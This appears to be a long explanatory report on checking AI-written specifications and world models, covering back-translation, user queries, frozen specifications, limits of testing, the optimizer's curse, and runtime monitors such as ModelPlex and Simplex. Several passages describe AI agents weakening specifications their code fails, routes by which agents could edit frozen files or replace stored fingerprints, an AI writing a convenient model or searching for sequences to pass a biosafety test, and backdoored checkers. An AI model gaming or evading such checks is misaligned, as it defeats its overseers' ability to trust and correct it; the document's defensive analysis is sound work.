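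Equivalence proofs can also correct an unreliable judge. GPT-5.2 gave different grades to nine pairs of translations that Lean then proved equivalent.

### Translating back into English

Most people who know what a system should do can't read Lean, but an AI can translate the formal text back into English for them to compare with what they asked for. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a blind version of this check for textbook theorems. One AI is given only the Lean statement to translate, so it can't simply repeat what the textbook's author meant. Another AI compares the translation with the textbook and checks whether each version implies the other.

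This check should catch large changes, such as "prime" for "odd" or a missing condition. It is much less likely to catch the mistakes described above, because they come from details of Lean that ordinary English leaves out. A natural translation of the faulty Fermat statement begins "for all natural numbers a, b and c", which sounds right to a reader who doesn't count 0 as a natural number. A translator would probably turn Lean's minimum function back into the textbook's wording, "the least number such that", which omits the 0 that Lean returns when there is no minimum.

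Bastounis and colleagues add that someone must also check the back-translation, because it may not match the formal text. A translator that writes "natural numbers, including 0" would help, but it would have to select the details that matter to this reader. Spelling out every detail would make the text about as hard to read as the original Lean.

### Asking the user

All the checks so far depend on something a person has already written down. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Tools should therefore ask the user a few well-chosen questions.

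His example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would keep a single copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another would remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A user shown both results can pick the one they meant in a second, without reading any logic.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri developed with colleagues, looks for such examples automatically. An AI writes several candidate programs for the same request, and TiCoder finds inputs on which they give different results. It shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". Suppose the request is for the shared elements of two lists, and TiCoder proposes the output [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user answers "no", TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps repeats. In a small controlled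 study with 15 professional developers, using short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

TiCoder's questions can only cover differences among its candidates. If the AI misreads a request the same way every time, all the candidates will share the mistake and the user will never be asked about it. For the grid, ten candidate controllers might all cut off the hospital's district because the request doesn't mention hospitals. Generating enough different candidates also takes a lot of computation for large programs, as Lahiri acknowledges. And the user has to know the answer to each question, which is easy for a list of five numbers but may not be for a failure of three power lines in a storm.

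### Why Philipp freezes his specifications

In Philipp's verification farm, agents write the specifications as well as the code and proofs, so he has to stop them from weakening a specification that their code fails to meet. A person first checks whether each specification matches the intent, and other agents look for counterexamples. The farm then freezes the text. If an agent later tries to edit a frozen file while working on the code, the software around the agent blocks the edit. If a specification seems unworkable, the agent can report the conflict with evidence but cannot resolve it itself. The Lean tool comparator protects theorem statements in a similar way.

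A small program can check whether a file has changed since its review, because it only has to compare the file with a stored copy or fingerprint. But when Philipp tested three ways of editing a frozen specification, two worked, because the protection covered the agents' editing tools but not ordinary system commands. He closed both gaps, but the protection runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that wrote to the file through a Python script could also replace the stored fingerprint.

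Freezing a specification keeps its text as the reviewers approved it but does not make it correct, since reviewers can approve a wrong text. Philipp acknowledges this limit and says that nobody can prove a specification adequate. One of the farm's specifications, which gives the meaning of an internal language used by Verus, failed four of its six reviews before he froze it, although the farm's own tool had reported complete success each time.

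Reviewers can also miss what a specification leaves out. The frozen specification for the checker of SAT certificates requires only that the formula be unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a certificate. Philipp points out that a checker with a back door could meet this specification. Such a checker might reject valid certificates whenever a secret trigger appears in the input, or send a copy of the input to an outsider. He did not build either one. A reviewer who thought of the first back door could require a proof that the checker accepts every valid certificate, but ruling out the second would need a separate argument about where the program sends data.

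Philipp uses examples as well as review to check specifications. To check the specification of answer-set programs, the farm calculated the results of 958 small programs from the formal definitions and compared them with an established solver's results. The results matched every time, which is good evidence that the specification is right for programs of that size.

Even published standards contain mistakes. The farm takes some of its definitions from SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that has been widely used for years. One of the standard's definitions has a misplaced bracket. Another, for conversion to floating-point numbers, differs from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs when read literally. Philipp's specifications follow the standard's evident intent, so a person again had to decide what a text was supposed to mean.

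### When nobody has settled the intent

Lahiri distinguishes translating a complete text into logic from formalising a request that was incomplete from the start. A textbook theorem is usually complete, apart from conventions that other mathematicians can explain. A contest problem comes with an official judge. Most safety requirements are closer to the request to remove duplicates, but they leave much more open and there is no single user to ask.

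Suppose a storm has damaged the grid. The controller can cut power to 40,000 homes for two hours, or keep them connected with a 5% chance of a blackout across the whole region. The grid operator, the hospital, the regulator and the residents may each give a different answer, and some may change their minds after living through either outcome. A tool like TiCoder could collect all their answers but could not determine which one belongs in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle such matters through collective deliberation. Until that happens, a checker has no correct specification to compare the AI's draft with.

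The intent behind a theorem also stays the same after someone writes it down, but a grid specification written in 2026 may apply ten years later to a network with millions of home batteries. Nobody will have asked the people who wrote it whether the controller may drain those batteries during a shortage, and they may never have thought about it. The text will still either permit or forbid this, even though nobody decided which it should do.

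Words such as "harm" or "manipulation" in a specification for an AI system make this difficulty worse. Everyone who understands the sorted-list problem agrees that position 3 is wrong when the first 20 is at position 1, but people disagree about whether an AI adviser manipulates a customer when it mentions only a product's advantages. Test examples for such a specification would record the judgements of whoever chose them.

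Some safety properties are narrow enough to avoid most of this. Programmers largely agree on what it means for a program never to read memory outside its own area, and a specification of that property can draw on decades of examples and earlier definitions. For broader properties, the checks can still help people decide what they mean. If two draft specifications differ, a prover or a test generator can often produce a concrete case that one allows and the other forbids. The people responsible for the system can then decide whether to allow that case and record their decision before anyone tries to prove that the system complies.

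## Why can a proof checker not tell whether a world model is accurate?

Suppose a model of the power grid includes the rule that the frequency never changes by more than 0.1 hertz per second, and its author submits ten years of measurements that all fit the rule. The rule also applies to tomorrow, which the measurements don't cover. Any world model includes claims about observations nobody has made yet, because people want to use it to predict what an AI system's actions would lead to.

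This means that no checker can determine from a file whether the model is accurate. Two worlds could have the same history up to midnight tonight. In the first, the grid always obeys the rule. In the second, a common type of solar inverter reacts badly to tomorrow's heatwave, and the frequency falls by 0.3 hertz in one second. Because both worlds have the same past, the author submits the same file in each, so the checker reaches the same verdict. However long the file or clever the checker, it is wrong in the second world if it accepts the model and in the first if it rejects it.

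If a file contains a correct proof of a theorem from given axioms, the theorem follows from those axioms in every world, so the proof cannot be correct in one world and wrong in another.

Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and people still rely on bridges despite it. The important question for safety is how much confidence a given body of evidence can support.

### Models of open systems

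In the early 1990s, American agencies were using computer models of groundwater to judge whether nuclear waste would stay safely under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Modellers often described such models as "verified". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) objected that verifying a statement means demonstrating its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as logic or mathematics. In an open system, something outside the description can always affect the result. The paper gives the example of someone who sincerely promises to stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the person's mother has died, a circumstance that nobody had thought of when the promise was made.

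A groundwater model is also open in more technical ways. It needs values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere in the region, but hydrologists measure this in small samples at a few places and have to estimate it for blocks that may be kilometres wide. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere could change the flow of the water, and getting perfect values would mean digging up the whole region.

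A good fit to past data can also be misleading, because two errors may cancel out. When a power station fails, how fast the grid's frequency falls depends on the lost power divided by the grid's inertia, which is the resistance of its spinning machines to a change of speed. Suppose a modeller believes a past failure removed 600 megawatts when it removed 500, and also overestimates the inertia by 20%. The errors cancel, so the model reproduces the recorded fall exactly. The next time the grid loses 500 megawatts, and the operator measures the loss correctly, the frequency will fall 20% faster than the model predicts.

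Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared a model's forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had predicted it accurately. The modellers had usually misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in it, and several had tuned their models to records too short to show the full range of natural conditions.

They conclude that observations, especially numerous and varied ones, can confirm a model to some degree but can never verify it. They write that showing that a model accurately represents a real system is "not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer, whom they cite, had used the same words about guaranteeing a program's performance by proof.

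By this standard no law of physics counts as verified either, so the conclusion doesn't separate good models from bad ones. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) lists modellers who consider validation essential, others who consider it impossible, and others who think a model can only be shown to be invalid. Some of this disagreement is about words. A grid operator doesn't need certainty, but does need some idea of how often the grid will do something the model rules out. One can calculate how much tests can help to estimate that frequency.

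### How long a test would have to run

Suppose that each trial of a system fails independently with probability p. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would make this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a bound of about 1%.

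A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. To support that rate by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

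Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. A national grid exists only once, and testing simulated copies of it would only compare the model with itself.

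Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result by a different method. They show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Reaching even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer can draw a strong conclusion from a short test only by starting with a strong belief. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must more or less believe from the start that the system will run that long.

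Both papers are about software, but the arithmetic applies to any rare event, including the real grid doing something its model rules out. If this hasn't happened in ten years, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens no more often than about once every 3.3 years on average.

Even that bound is too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. Ten years contain about 87,660 hours, but calm hours are too similar to count as independent trials. If the grid deviates from its model only in severe storms and the record covers 30 of them, there are only 30 useful trials, and the bound is about 10% per storm.

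Future conditions also have to resemble the test conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. By the formula above, that conclusion has 63% confidence, and 95% would take three million miles. They point out that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the test miles would no longer represent the traffic the car faces.

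Modellers often reach very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But independence is then an assumption about the world, and Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish it. Suppose that joint failures really happen once in ten million hours. A century of testing would then have about a 92% chance of finding none. The testers might take this as confirmation of independence and underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of 1,000. Two power lines that pass through the same forest, for example, could easily fail together more often than independence would predict.

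### What search does to a model

The calculations so far assume that nobody chose the trials because of the model's errors. When an AI system searches for the plan that looks best in a model, it tends to choose plans that the model is wrong about.

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans for the grid, each of which would really cause 10 hours of outages a year. The model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one hour. An inspector who tried out some plans at random would find that the model was right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted outages, which is the one the model underestimates most. With 1,000 plans, that underestimate averages about 3.2 hours, so the model predicts about 6.8 hours of outages for a plan that would cause 10. With a million plans, the underestimate averages about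 4.9 hours, and the prediction falls to about 5.1.

This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a paper on planning with learned world models, gives a rough formula for it, σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of plans. For the numbers above, the formula gives 3.7 and 5.3, which are slightly too high.

Searching does help when some plans really are better than others. Suppose the true outages also vary from plan to plan, with a standard deviation of one hour around the same average of 10. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then has a predicted outage of about 5.4 hours and a true outage of about 7.7, so the real improvement is only half as large as predicted. *Search or Scoring?* also proves that the chosen plan is worse than the best available one by at most 2σ√(2 log N) on average, provided that the list of plans doesn't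 depend on the errors. If the errors are small compared with the differences between plans, searching does little harm.

Several experiments from 2026 show this problem in planners. *CriticJEPA* (2026) let a planner refine its plans for a simulated robot in a maze in up to 90 steps, then ran the candidate plans from the same saved state. The extra refinement improved the plans' scores in the model much more than it improved the robot's actual results. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points to older cases in robotics, where controllers optimised in a simulator routinely exploit its differences from real physics.

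A world model that is accurate on average can still be unsafe to rely on, because a few moments may decide the outcome. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined three families of world models on 26 Atari games. The researchers replaced imagined frames with real ones, a pair at a time, to find where the predicted score went wrong. The errors were concentrated at moments when the player scored or the game ended. A grid model could likewise predict thousands of ordinary hours correctly but get the few minutes after a fault wrong.

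Other results are milder. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual results on a task that involves swinging a simulated two-part pendulum upright. Its planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all of them were too optimistic, by nearly the same amount. Its main method, which uses gradients to improve plans, showed no sign of exploiting the model more than random sampling did. But frequent replanning does not always solve the problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes when it received only the first observation, and in 30% when it received the real outcome of every step.

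All of these are neural networks that learned to predict games or simulated robots, and none came with a proof. A model that experts had written and audited would probably contain fewer errors, but the optimizer's curse still occurs when a planner compares many plans using a model with some errors.

A proof can protect against this problem if the model supplies limits on outcomes instead of estimates. If no prediction is ever wrong by more than two hours, a plan predicted to cause six hours of outages will cause at most eight, no matter how many plans the AI compared. But the limit has to hold for every plan. If it fails for one plan in 100,000, an inspector who tries 10,000 random plans has a 90% chance of finding no exception. An AI that compares a million plans will encounter about ten exceptions, and it will choose one of them if the error makes that plan look best.

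### Does a model have to be exact?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against the main threats from AI. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson objects that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof covered the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. He also objects that a proof about the world needs detailed data on its initial conditions, the state of everything relevant at the start.

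Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect, but she argues that safety requires a model to be sound, not complete. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A model that allows a machine's temperature to be anything below 50 degrees is sound whether the actual temperature is 31 or 49. Such a model is an overapproximation, so a proof that covers everything the model allows also covers what actually happens.

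Her answer on initial conditions is similar. A limit can be calculated from a range of starting values, without the exact data that an exact forecast needs. For example, if a power line is between 20 and 40 degrees now and can warm by at most 5 degrees in the next ten minutes, it will stay below 50 degrees over that time.

This deals with Dickson's demand for complete data, but someone still has to establish that the line is between 20 and 40 degrees and can't warm faster. For systems that perceive the world through machine learning, even the starting range is hard to guarantee. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a self-driving car with a guard, a conventional program that simulates each proposed action in the car's model of the road and blocks dangerous ones. Engineers can check the guard thoroughly, but a perception system builds the model from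 camera images, and nobody can guarantee that the model is accurate. If the perception system mistakes a concrete block for a cardboard box, the guard will let the car drive over it.

One remedy they discuss is an emergency brake whose model overapproximates the danger by treating every obstruction ahead as a threat. Radar and the physics of braking are enough to support this model in limited conditions, such as highway driving below 80 miles per hour. But the car will also brake hard for cardboard boxes, and the model doesn't include the traffic behind, which may then run into the car.

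Overapproximation is similar to the old engineering practice of adding design margins. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers use margins to guard against errors in their models, for instance by building a bridge for more weight than it will ever carry. This works because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. They doubt that margins work for software, which may fail on a particular combination of inputs rather than under excessive load. A margin also covers only quantities in the model. Even a generous limit on a transformer's temperature doesn't allow for the electric currents that a solar storm can produce in long power lines.

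The modeller could widen the model until it leaves nothing out, but then it may become useless. If at most two lines can fail at once in a power grid with 100 lines, a proof has to cover 5,051 combinations. If three can fail, it has to cover 166,751. A model in which any number can fail covers every possible combination of line failures, but no controller can supply power when all 100 lines are down, so no proof of safety exists. The modeller therefore has to limit how many lines can fail at once, and choosing that limit requires knowing how many a storm could bring down.

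Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic whom Ammann answers, thinks this middle ground is out of reach for the problems that matter. In a comment on her post, he calls it "risible" to claim that a model can feasibly be sound and still rule something out. He also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach can work, but powerful AI in general to argue that it is needed. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, which are scientifically well understood, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She expects AI to help experts model more complex systems.

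Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI capable of seizing control is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too, because such an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a safety proof has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs an accurate model of only one.

They also suggest representing uncertainty in the model, for example by spreading probability over many candidate models. The guarantee then weakens where the candidates disagree, as it should. But if all the candidates leave out solar storms, they will agree and the guarantee will look strong.

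### Ruling out a virus

Ammann's most detailed example concerns machines that make DNA to order. Dickson had argued that nobody could prove such a machine safe, because predicting how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction, such as how often a patient will cough, would require this. To show that a virus can't infect anyone, it is enough to show that it can't get into human cells. A program would model how each protein that the virus's genes encode interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The virus passes the test if no pair lets it in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and she accepts this for the sake of caution.

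The overapproximation in this example reduces trillions of cells and years of illness to a long list of small, separate calculations. Ammann says even these are currently too hard.

Whether the list is complete depends on facts about viruses, and two well-known viruses show where it could fail. HIV normally needs two different human proteins, CD4 and a co-receptor, to enter a cell. A program that modelled one pair of proteins at a time could classify HIV as safe because neither pair was sufficient for entry. Ammann's later suggestion, to flag any sequence whose protein binds strongly to a human membrane protein, would probably catch HIV but might miss hepatitis D. Hepatitis D has no gene for its outer coat, which it takes from hepatitis B in people who carry both viruses, so its own genes don't encode the protein that gets it into the cell.

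A modeller can repair both gaps by testing combinations of human proteins and by adding the proteins of every virus a person might already carry. But the repairs come from virologists who have studied HIV and hepatitis D in patients and laboratories. A proof checker would have accepted a proof based on the original list, because the list is consistent.

Suppose the repaired model correctly flags 200 viruses known to infect people. By the 3/n rule, it misses at most about 1.5% of viruses, provided new ones resemble a random selection of the known ones. That might be good enough for natural viruses. But an AI looking for a sequence to get past the test would not choose at random, and it could try millions of sequences against the model before ordering one.

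### The known laws of physics

Omohundro's more fundamental reply to Dickson is to argue that people already have a complete formal understanding of the physics behind everyday life, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity describe everything in ordinary experience and fail only in places like the centres of black holes. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, likewise argue that today's best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. A specification could require the system to stay within those domains.

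If this is right, a proof checker can do part of the job. Suppose a detailed model tracks a transformer's exact temperature, and a simpler one records only whether it is below 80 degrees. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if it allows a matching step for every step possible in the detailed one. For example, if the temperature can rise from 79.9 to 80.1 degrees in a second in the detailed model, the simpler one must allow a change from "below 80" to "80 or above". Both models are formal texts, so a prover can show that no step is missing, and a small checker can confirm the proof. Such a proof is the only way to show conclusively that an overapproximation leaves nothing out, and it does so only relative to the more detailed model.

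The detailed model then has to be checked in the same way, and the chain of checks has to end somewhere. Omohundro would end it at the laws of physics, which is a reasonable choice. Physicists have tested these laws for decades, and every project can use the same set, much as one kernel can check every proof.

Nobody has built such a chain for anything like a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense, and propose to build the chain in stages, from particles to atoms to molecules to fluids. Engineers now predict how a transformer ages from measured properties of its copper, oil and paper insulation, not from calculations that start with electrons and quarks. Using such measurements in place of a proof at any stage brings back the limits of testing.

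Even a complete chain would start from facts that the laws of physics don't contain, such as which transformers the operator installed, how worn they are and what the weather will be. Those laws alone don't determine whether a tree stands next to the power line, so someone has to inspect the site to find out.

Theory can still justify much more confidence than testing alone. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while a better understanding of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the theory gave engineers a justified strong belief to start from, so they did not have to observe each new design for centuries first. That belief covers the kinds of failure the theory describes, such as too much weight on a beam.

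### Changing the world to fit the model

Omohundro also argues, against critics, that engineers can design a system so that a simple model of it is accurate, rather than having to model whatever they find. Chip makers do this when they follow design rules that keep their circuits predictable. Hydrologists can't redesign the rock under Yucca Mountain, but the builders of a data centre can seal its doors, shield its cables and limit an attacker to a few digital channels, so that the model has much less to cover.

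In his comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explains that he and Tegmark had in mind DNA machines that would make only sequences on a permitted list, which a biosafety board might draw up. They never intended a program to judge whether a sequence is dangerous. A very small program can check whether a sequence is on the list, and searching through millions of alternatives would not help an AI get around that check.

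This design can't approve anything new automatically, so every new medicine has to wait for the board. The board's members still have to decide whether a sequence is harmless, relying on the same incomplete knowledge of biology as Ammann's model. But they can take months over each decision and order experiments, and an AI can't change the list.

Dickson asks how anyone can know that the physical machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular device, but agrees that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Someone has to inspect the machine to check for tampering.

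## Which small mechanical checks on a world model exist, and what do they establish?

A runtime monitor compares a world model's predictions with measurements while a system is running, though no program can confirm all of those predictions in advance. An interactive proof about data lets someone with few measurements test a claim that an untrusted party bases on many. Both checks can be small programs, and researchers have proved theorems about what follows when they accept.

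### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a model that already has a safety proof and works out what a monitor has to measure for the proof to apply to the real system. Its running example is a water tank. A controller measures the level x and sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The flow can add or drain at most 1 litre per second. To prevent an overflow, the model allows only flows with f ≤ (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level.

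Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 94, and the controller acts at least every 10 seconds. The controller may then add at most 0.6 litres per second, so the level can't pass 100 before it acts again. The theorem prover KeYmaera X, which has its own small kernel, can prove that every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and the tank's capacity, m. But a real tank may have a sticking valve, and the real control program may break the rule.

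An alarm that sounds when the level passes the maximum would come too late. ModelPlex instead checks whether each pair of successive observations fits the model. To find the condition for this, it tries to prove that some run of the model leads from the earlier observation to the later one, with letters in place of the measured numbers. Step by step, the prover turns the model into conditions on those letters. The controller's choice becomes a limit on the flow, and the differential equation for the water becomes its solution, the old level plus flow times time. Conditions that hold for all numbers need no further attention. The rest form the monitor:

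- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
- x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Here x is the earlier level, x⁺ the later one, f⁺ the flow and t⁺ the time since the controller last acted. If the controller adds 0.5 litres per second for ten seconds, the level should rise from 94 to 99. A reading of 99.5 violates the second condition, even though the tank is not yet full. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars and describes the check as finishing the proof at runtime by plugging in the measurements.

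Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is safe at its latest observation if it started in a state the safety proof covers and every pair of observations since then has passed the monitor's check. Each passing pair matches a step of the model, so the whole sequence matches a run of the model, and the proof covers every run. The monitor therefore checks whether two readings fit the model instead of whether the model is accurate. This check meets most of the conditions for a small checker, except that its evidence has to come from sensors.

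The controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. Each monitor is a formula, and evaluating it takes time proportional to its length. Monitors for a whole model can be much longer. For the speed-limit system, an older version of the tool produced one with 19,850 operations, partly because it repeated similar conditions for many branches of the proof.

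In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tried the result on ordinary robotics hardware. They also verified KeYmaera X in Isabelle, so fewer parts of the chain have to be taken on trust. By their account, safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as the model describes, which the monitors check at runtime.

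### What happens after an alarm

A controller monitor tests each command before it takes effect and replaces a bad one with a safe default. A model monitor compares what happens next with what the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with both. After four seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor stopped it. At twelve seconds a disturbance began to add a little water. The commands still passed the controller monitor's test, so only the model monitor raised an alarm, at the next check two seconds later. The tank stayed safe because the disturbance was small enough for the backup action to correct.

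ModelPlex adds a prediction monitor to guarantee safety until the next check. The monitor checks whether the system would remain safe under every deviation from the model up to a given size. Someone has to supply that size, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real deviation is larger. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no controller can guarantee safety if reality can deviate from the model without limit between observations.

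The backup action usually comes from a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. When necessary, a decision module switches to a simple controller that has a safety proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and pulling up.

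*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over there and keep the system within its limits from then on. The switch to the simple controller has to happen while the system is still in a recoverable state. A common rule is to switch when the system is as close to the edge of the recoverable states as the furthest it could move before the next decision.

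Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that even the backup controller needs no proof in advance. Instead, a program checks proposed sequences of commands while the system runs. If a new sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the system follows a stored sequence that has already passed. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

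Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this would make advanced AI controllers easier to verify. The check only has to look a few steps ahead and show that the backup could still recover. But the set of recoverable states, or the simulation that replaces it, also comes from a model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly notes that the guarantees of switching rules calculated in advance depend on the accuracy of the underlying certificates.

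Ammann again proposes a monitor to deal with inaccurate models. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that uses three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Nobody has proved a limit on this approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when real bounces differ from the simulated ones and switch to a backup, though the robot would lose a point if the monitor reacted too late.

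### A car on a wet road

A late alarm is more serious for a car. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its model assumes that it brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so the model gives 400/10 = 40 metres. The safety proof therefore allows the car to wait until an obstacle is 40 metres away before braking. But the road is wet, so the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 400/8 = 50 metres.

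After 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed should be 19.5 m/s, but the sensor reads 19.6. The monitor correctly detects that the car's motion no longer matches the model. The obstacle is now 38 metres away, and the car would have to brake at about 5.05 m/s² to stop in time, which the wet road doesn't allow. The backup controller can only keep braking. When the car has covered the 40 metres, its speed is √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

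A margin of 10 metres would prevent this. The car would start braking at 50 metres on any road, or at 52 if the controller decides only every 0.1 seconds, because the car can travel another 2 metres between decisions. In the model, "brakes at 5 m/s²" would become "brakes at 4 m/s² or more", an overapproximation that includes both roads.

With this margin, a monitor can make the car less cautious on dry roads. The car starts to brake at 52 metres and releases the brakes only when the readings show that the road is dry. Over 0.1 seconds, the speed falls by 0.5 m/s on a dry road and by 0.4 m/s on a wet one. If each reading can be wrong by up to Δ, the measured fall can be wrong by up to 2Δ. The readings are certain to distinguish the two roads only if 4Δ is less than the 0.1 m/s difference, so the sensor has to be accurate to better than 0.025 m/s. With a sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s, the car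 would have to brake for a little over 0.4 seconds before the readings were certain to distinguish them. This wastes some time on dry roads but is not dangerous, since the brakes stay on until then.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to inaccurate sensors like this one. The new monitor accepts two readings if some pair of true values within the sensor's error would fit the model. With an error of up to Δ = 0.1 m/s, it accepts any measured fall between 0.3 and 0.7 m/s per step, so the wet road's 0.4 can pass every time. These small discrepancies can add up, and after n steps the true speed may differ from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1), which is 2.2 m/s after ten steps.

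Mitsch and Platzer address this by carrying forward a range of possible true values, which each new reading can narrow. If the car had such a monitor, then after at most half a second on the wet road, no true speed would fit both the model and all the readings. The theorem assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds Δ. They leave broken sensors to other methods, such as combining several sensors.

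On ice, where the car brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop. If it starts braking 50 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, even though the monitor detects the ice within the first tenth of a second. Any margin therefore includes an assumption about how slippery the road can be. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a self-driving car has to keep checking the conditions under which engineers validated it, such as visibility and the state of the road. A thermometer could warn of ice before the car needs to brake.

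### What a monitor can miss

A monitor measures only the quantities that matter to its model and the safety proof. In the water-tank example, the water's temperature can change without setting off an alarm, which is harmless. But if a model of the power grid includes only frequencies and line loads, its monitor won't raise an alarm when the controller cuts off power to a hospital. The monitor compares the world with the model, so it can't show that the specification left something out.

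Checking live readings against the model offers some protection against an AI system that writes a convenient model. If the AI leaves out a way for transformers to fail so that its plan passes, the first such failure will probably produce readings that the model rules out. The operator then learns that the model is wrong, and frequent alarms indicate that it needs revision. But by then the failure has already begun, and there may be less time to react than the model predicted.

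Some systems also have no safe fallback state. A car can stop at the roadside, but a grid has to keep supplying power, and nobody can take back a dangerous DNA sequence once a machine has made and shipped it. Mitsch and Platzer make a similar distinction between ordinary software, which can often stop when a check fails, and physical systems, where nobody can reverse time and try something else. It is easy to discard a controller's bad command before it takes effect, but an error in the model shows up only through its physical effects.

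### Checking a learner's claim with few samples

A monitor needs a system that is already running, but someone buying a model wants to know beforehand whether it is good. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a seller who has supposedly collected plenty of good data and trained a good model on it. The buyer can measure the model's accuracy, but if it is 80%, the buyer still doesn't know whether a better seller could have reached 95%.

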